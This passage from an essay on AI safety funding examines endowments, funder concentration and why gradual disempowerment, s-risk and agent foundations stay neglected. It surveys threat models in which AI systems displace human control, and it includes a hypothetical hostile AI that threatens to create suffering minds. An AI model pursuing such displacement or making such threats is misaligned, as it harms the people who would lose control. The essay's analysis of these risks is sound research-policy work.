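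*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* proposes splitting Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. It suggests asking whether another funder could take over if an organisation's main supporter left. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees have no such replacement, and some worry about this. A split would give rejected applicants a second place to apply. But according to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Good Ventures has no staff of its own and Cari Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving. Two organisations that relied on her and Moskovitz might still avoid the same subjects.

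An endowment protects an organisation better, because a donor who gives the money up front can't withdraw it after an unwelcome report. The Future of Life Institute has something close to an endowment, since Vitalik Buterin, whose fortune didn't come from an AI company, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665 million. The institute was early to fund research on concentrated power, but this is only one example, and it may have been interested in the subject anyway.

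Endowments are expensive. The grants recommended for Redwood come to about $35 million a year. An endowment that paid out 5% annually would need:

$35 million ÷ 0.05 = $700 million

A $700 million endowment would mean paying about 20 years of Redwood's grants at once, or roughly two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. The endowment would also have to hold few AI shares, because a crash in their price after an accident could still cut Redwood's budget. Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more to organisations now than in two years. A donor who shares that view will find it hard to justify locking up that much for decades to protect one investigator's independence.

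## Which risks are hard to fund because they lack an accepted method?

Some subjects, such as gradual disempowerment, s-risk and the mathematical theory of agents, get little research even though no sponsor would lose much from it. People disagree about what progress on them would look like, so grantmakers struggle to judge proposals.

A subject like this could be neglected for any of four reasons. People may doubt that the risk is real, or they may accept the risk but doubt that research would reduce it. Too few people may have the right training, or willing researchers may have nobody to pay them. A new donor could fix a lack of money within months, while training people takes years. If the doubts are justified, the subject may deserve to stay small.

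### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the subject its name. The paper starts from the observation that economies and governments mostly serve human interests, despite wars and pollution. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.

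AI could remove that need. A firm that has replaced its staff doesn't have to keep workers content, and a state that gets its revenue from AI companies doesn't depend on taxing wages. Firms and governments that keep people in charge may lose to rivals that don't. The damage can spread, because an economy that no longer serves people can influence governments, and AI-made culture can lead voters to give up more control. Eventually people might be unable to take control back, and in the extreme case might die out. None of this requires an AI system to deceive anyone or seek power.

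80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* gives examples of how disempowerment might happen. A financial firm does well with AI traders, so its competitors copy it. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find they don't understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. The early adopters all benefit, so they have no reason to stop.

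Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at Forethought, doubts that everyone would gradually lose power to well-aligned AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he points out that people will still own shares and other capital when their work is worthless. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to human owners, who will also decide which culture to pay for. Most people might lose their power, but to a small elite rather than to AI. Davidson doesn't see how the few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies would then lose control as well, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. He thinks well-aligned AI could disempower everyone, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

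Defenders of the argument reply that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control over it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and someone who loses their investments can't go back to earning wages if nobody needs workers. But the history of the monarchy also supports the sceptics. English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought back, and Charles I was executed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a slow drift.

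Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by alignment. Defenders think the danger remains even if every AI system does what its developer wants and approves of. Davidson thinks there would be much less to worry about if AI systems behaved that well. Experiments on today's models can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about how a whole society would behave.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse, whereas real societies also argue, organise and resist. Beliefs alone can also change events, as when customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before any such system exists. If he is right, the gradual scenarios are less likely, though the future isn't necessarily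 safer. Social scientists could study such resistance now, since people are already organising against AI.

### Finding something to measure

The published title of Kulveit and colleagues' paper begins with *Position*, a label that machine learning conferences use for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Turning the argument into experiments has been harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities as telling helpful assistance from harmful displacement, finding the points beyond which people lose too much influence, and measuring which remedies work. The same paper concludes that the subject still needs a formal framework to define it, even for military AI alone.

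Gradual loss of human control over institutions is hard to measure. Suppose the doctors at a hospital accept an AI system's advice in 70% of cases one year and 95% three years later. The doctors may have become less able to recognize and reject bad advice, or the advice may have improved. A researcher could find out by including ten wrong recommendations in a training exercise each year. If the doctors caught eight at first and only three later, they would have lost some control. But the exercise wouldn't measure whether the health service as a whole still answered to the public, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

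*Who's in Charge?* (2026) takes a similar approach with records of chatbot use. It looks for "situational disempowerment", which it distinguishes from deferring to an AI system. This matters to the larger threat because people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could start to drift from those values while people still have jobs.

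A small research community has formed around the subject. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, and his colleagues held a workshop in July 2025 with support from a University of Toronto institute, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced the third in the series for May 2026, with speakers on political economy, cultural evolution and military stability. A 2026 workshop at ICLR, one of the three big machine learning conferences, accepted a follow-up paper, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). The three-conference count excludes workshop papers, so this one would not appear in it.

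The funding is modest. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group* records a 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to Kulveit's group, for $400,000 plus $306,000 in matching funds. The group had five full-time staff in 2025, so $706,000 would cover about $141,000 per person for one year. Kulveit's group is one of only four organisations that 80,000 Hours names as places where someone might do relevant research, and the other three (Forethought, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities) mostly work on other things.

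Research on gradual disempowerment has some small sponsors, and doubts about how to make progress look like the bigger obstacle. Even 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to work on the problem, says it is unclear what would help. The work also calls for people who understand both machine learning and a subject such as economics, history or political science, and few people do.

Another reason to hold back, Davidson argues, is that people could study a slow danger as it developed, with better AI to help them, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond. This is a good argument against spending heavily on remedies now, but a weaker one against measurement, because nobody will be able to go back and test how well doctors judged difficult cases before they had AI advice.

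### S-risk

The few people who study risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) include Brian Tomasik and researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Macroscopic has funded. Manifund's figures don't show how much of Macroscopic's money goes to s-risks. 80,000 Hours lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", alongside gradual disempowerment.

Many people doubt that s-risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, is large enough to justify a separate subject. Suffering on that scale would probably require a civilisation far larger than ours, digital minds that can suffer, and some reason for their suffering to continue. People who accept all three may still prefer to work on preventing extinction. That choice depends partly on values, so a foundation can't settle the disagreement by paying for better evidence. Someone who thinks avoiding terrible suffering matters much more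 than creating happy lives will rank s-risk higher than someone who weighs the two equally.

It is also hard to tell whether the research is working. One proposal is to give AI systems surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats harmless. Suppose a hostile AI system threatens to create millions of suffering minds unless another system hands over its resources. Designers could make the second system care just as much about preventing something trivial, such as the drawing of a particular blue square. The hostile system could then threaten to draw the square instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

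Game theorists can work out when a surrogate goal ought to work. For example, it mustn't make the system that has it easier to exploit, or the system's owner will remove it. Researchers can also test small versions with language models. But they can't observe two very powerful systems threatening each other, and a proposal that worked in every simulation might still fail in a real conflict. A detailed study of which threats work best could also help someone make them, so some results may be unsafe to publish.

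Ana could study s-risk through her interest in groups of AI agents, but a reviewer would probably see her project as multi-agent safety. That label might help her get funding, because a grantmaker who thinks s-risk is too speculative may still pay for research on preventing conflict between AI systems. Macroscopic's donation to the Cooperative AI Foundation similarly funded a subject that people with many different worries could support. Counts of s-risk papers would therefore miss some of the research that people funded because they were concerned about s-risk.

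The relabelling narrows the subject, though, because research on conflict between AI systems covers only some of the ways that astronomical suffering could come about. Tomasik worries that an AI system pursuing a slightly wrong version of human values could cause such suffering without any conflict. That risk is harder to present as an ordinary problem in computer science. Someone who wanted to study it full-time would have few employers to choose from, even though the subject has a wealthy sponsor.

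### The mathematical theory of agents

Agent foundations researchers try to work out how an ideal goal-directed system would reason, so that people can predict and control very capable AI. MIRI made this its main research subject in 2013.

One of its problems is logical uncertainty. A computer that hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give each digit a one-in-ten chance, even though the answer is fixed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how to do this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Another problem is how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own, which would matter if an AI system had to decide whether to trust a copy of itself or a successor.

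In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's work so hard to evaluate that it set up a special review. MIRI submitted five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-reference. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer.

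Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one of the five papers did much better. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers also thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Progress since 2016 has made that condition look likely, which strengthens the doubt.

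The review has some weaknesses as evidence about the subject. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the research was good. Christiano and Amodei also became leaders of a rival approach based on experiments, but rivalry is a poor explanation for the verdict because Christiano was the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work.

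Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It was unsure of its own judgement, partly because few people were qualified to assess the research. It also expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional funders than most other projects would, and it wanted the field to include people who thought standard approaches might go badly wrong.

Its caution didn't last long. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) another of $2,652,500 over two. If MIRI received the money in equal yearly amounts, the two grants overlapped in 2019:

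$3.75 million ÷ 3 + $2.65 million ÷ 2 ≈ $2.6 million a year

That is more than MIRI's entire 2016 budget of about $2 million. These grants were for general support, so some went to other work, including a second research agenda closer to machine learning. Still, the field's largest funder supported the main institute for agent theory for years even though it doubted the theory's value.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. Its leaders still believed in the risk, but they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Good Ventures cut its support for groups like MIRI five months after the announcement, so those cuts can't explain the decision.

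Some of MIRI's theorists now work at Resolution. Other mathematical research on AI safety has more sponsors than it did in 2016. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, or at most £7.5 million in total. One is on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, and others are on checking software and hardware. Most of this work is not closely related to agent foundations. An attempt to prove that a chip does what its designers intended can succeed or fail within a couple of years, whereas a better theory of what it means to have a goal might not lead to a usable safeguard for decades.

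### Do jobs and grants discourage ambition?

In 2026 two researchers argued about whether the field should have more projects of this kind. The interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a page of short forum posts, that he wished the typical AI safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems. He thought jobs and funding discouraged people from doing so, and he thanked those whose ambitious work hadn't succeeded.

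Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed about jobs, because AI companies push their staff towards problems that matter to the company now. He disagreed about funding, and said he couldn't think of an ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more. He thought research on the inner workings of models had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful. He also thought the research was worse because it seemed ambitious. He wished the researchers had taken a practical approach earlier, or had been more careful in describing their progress.

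Interpretability has more papers than any other subdomain at the three big conferences, so even a modest loss per researcher would add up. But Shlegeris was giving an opinion. He didn't estimate the loss or say what those researchers should have done instead, and his own organisation specialises in control, which competes with interpretability for people and money. He didn't oppose all ambitious research, and was glad that people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work.

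Braun replied that some work on ambitious interpretability, deep learning theory and agent foundations had been worth pursuing. He agreed that people could get funding for it, but said they often gave up much money and recognition to do it. He guessed that Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher, could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at a company. Shlegeris noted that Byrnes did have funding.

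A Coefficient Giving grantmaker then said the foundation had made about $40 million in grants over the previous year to people using mathematics to seek stronger assurances of safety. That is about a ninth of what it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, so its grantmakers can't be avoiding theory altogether. The $40 million excludes the foundation's grant to Resolution, which is four times as large.

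Braun and Shlegeris disagree mainly about how the expected value of ambitious work compares with that of ordinary work. For example, an ambitious project with a 2% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of 2 units, while a safer project with a 60% chance of producing three has an expected value of 1.8.

ambitious project: 0.02 × 100 = 2

safer project: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8

With a 2% chance of success, the ambitious project has an expected benefit of two units, which is slightly better than the safer project. If the true chance is 1%, the expected benefit falls to one unit and the safer project is clearly better. Grantmakers can't reliably tell a 2% chance from a 1% chance, and a long record of failures would be consistent with either, so sensible people can disagree about the same proposal for years.

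A shortage of qualified reviewers makes this worse. One person in the discussion thought that only a few dozen people could properly evaluate the more obscure proposals, and that most of them had strong opinions and favourite projects. Another said that leading interpretability researchers could review many more proposals than funders asked them to. Both could be right, since interpretability has far more experts than agent foundations. Open Philanthropy also struggled in 2016 to find people to assess MIRI's papers.

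Braun later said he wasn't blaming grantmakers. He thought people whose work had no short-term milestones would be hard to fund or employ in any field, especially if they had little experience. More money would help only partly, because funders would still have to decide which unproven researchers to back.

### When is neglect justified?

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens on many other risks. That gap alone doesn't prove a mistake. Benjamin Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* explains that a problem should be big and possible to make progress on, as well as neglected.

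Davidson's guess about gradual disempowerment can show how these combine. Assume that each doubling of the number of researchers brings about the same additional benefit. The best number of researchers for a subject is then proportional to the size of the risk multiplied by how much research reduces it. If 1,000 people is right for alignment and control, and gradual disempowerment is a tenth as large a risk, it should have:

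1,000 × 1/10 = 100 researchers

That is far more people than seem to work on gradual disempowerment now, even though the estimate comes from a sceptic. But if research on it is also only a fifth as useful as research on alignment and control, the number drops to 20. Davidson's argument for waiting would lower it further for now. The right number could be close to the present one or several times larger, depending on how useful the research would be, which can't be measured by counting papers.

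Paper counts can also make a subject look smaller than it is. Jedlička works at a philosophy institute in Prague, so a search of machine learning conferences would not find his work. A theorist may also spend three years on one paper, while a colleague who tests chatbots writes six in that time.

The opinions that funders use to rank subjects also have problems. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and Davidson works on a rival threat model. The judgements of 80,000 Hours and Davidson could still be right, but newcomers who follow them may all avoid the same subjects, and then nobody will find out whether those subjects were as hard as they looked.

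Funders could learn more by paying for a few serious attempts to develop a method and deciding in advance what would count as success. For gradual disempowerment, a foundation might give three teams two years to measure how much influence people keep over decisions in hospitals or local government. If the teams' measures agreed and helped predict which institutions would later struggle to overrule their AI systems, the foundation would have a reason to fund more work on the subject. If the teams couldn't agree on what to measure, it would have a better reason than it has today to keep funding small, though it might also have picked the wrong teams.
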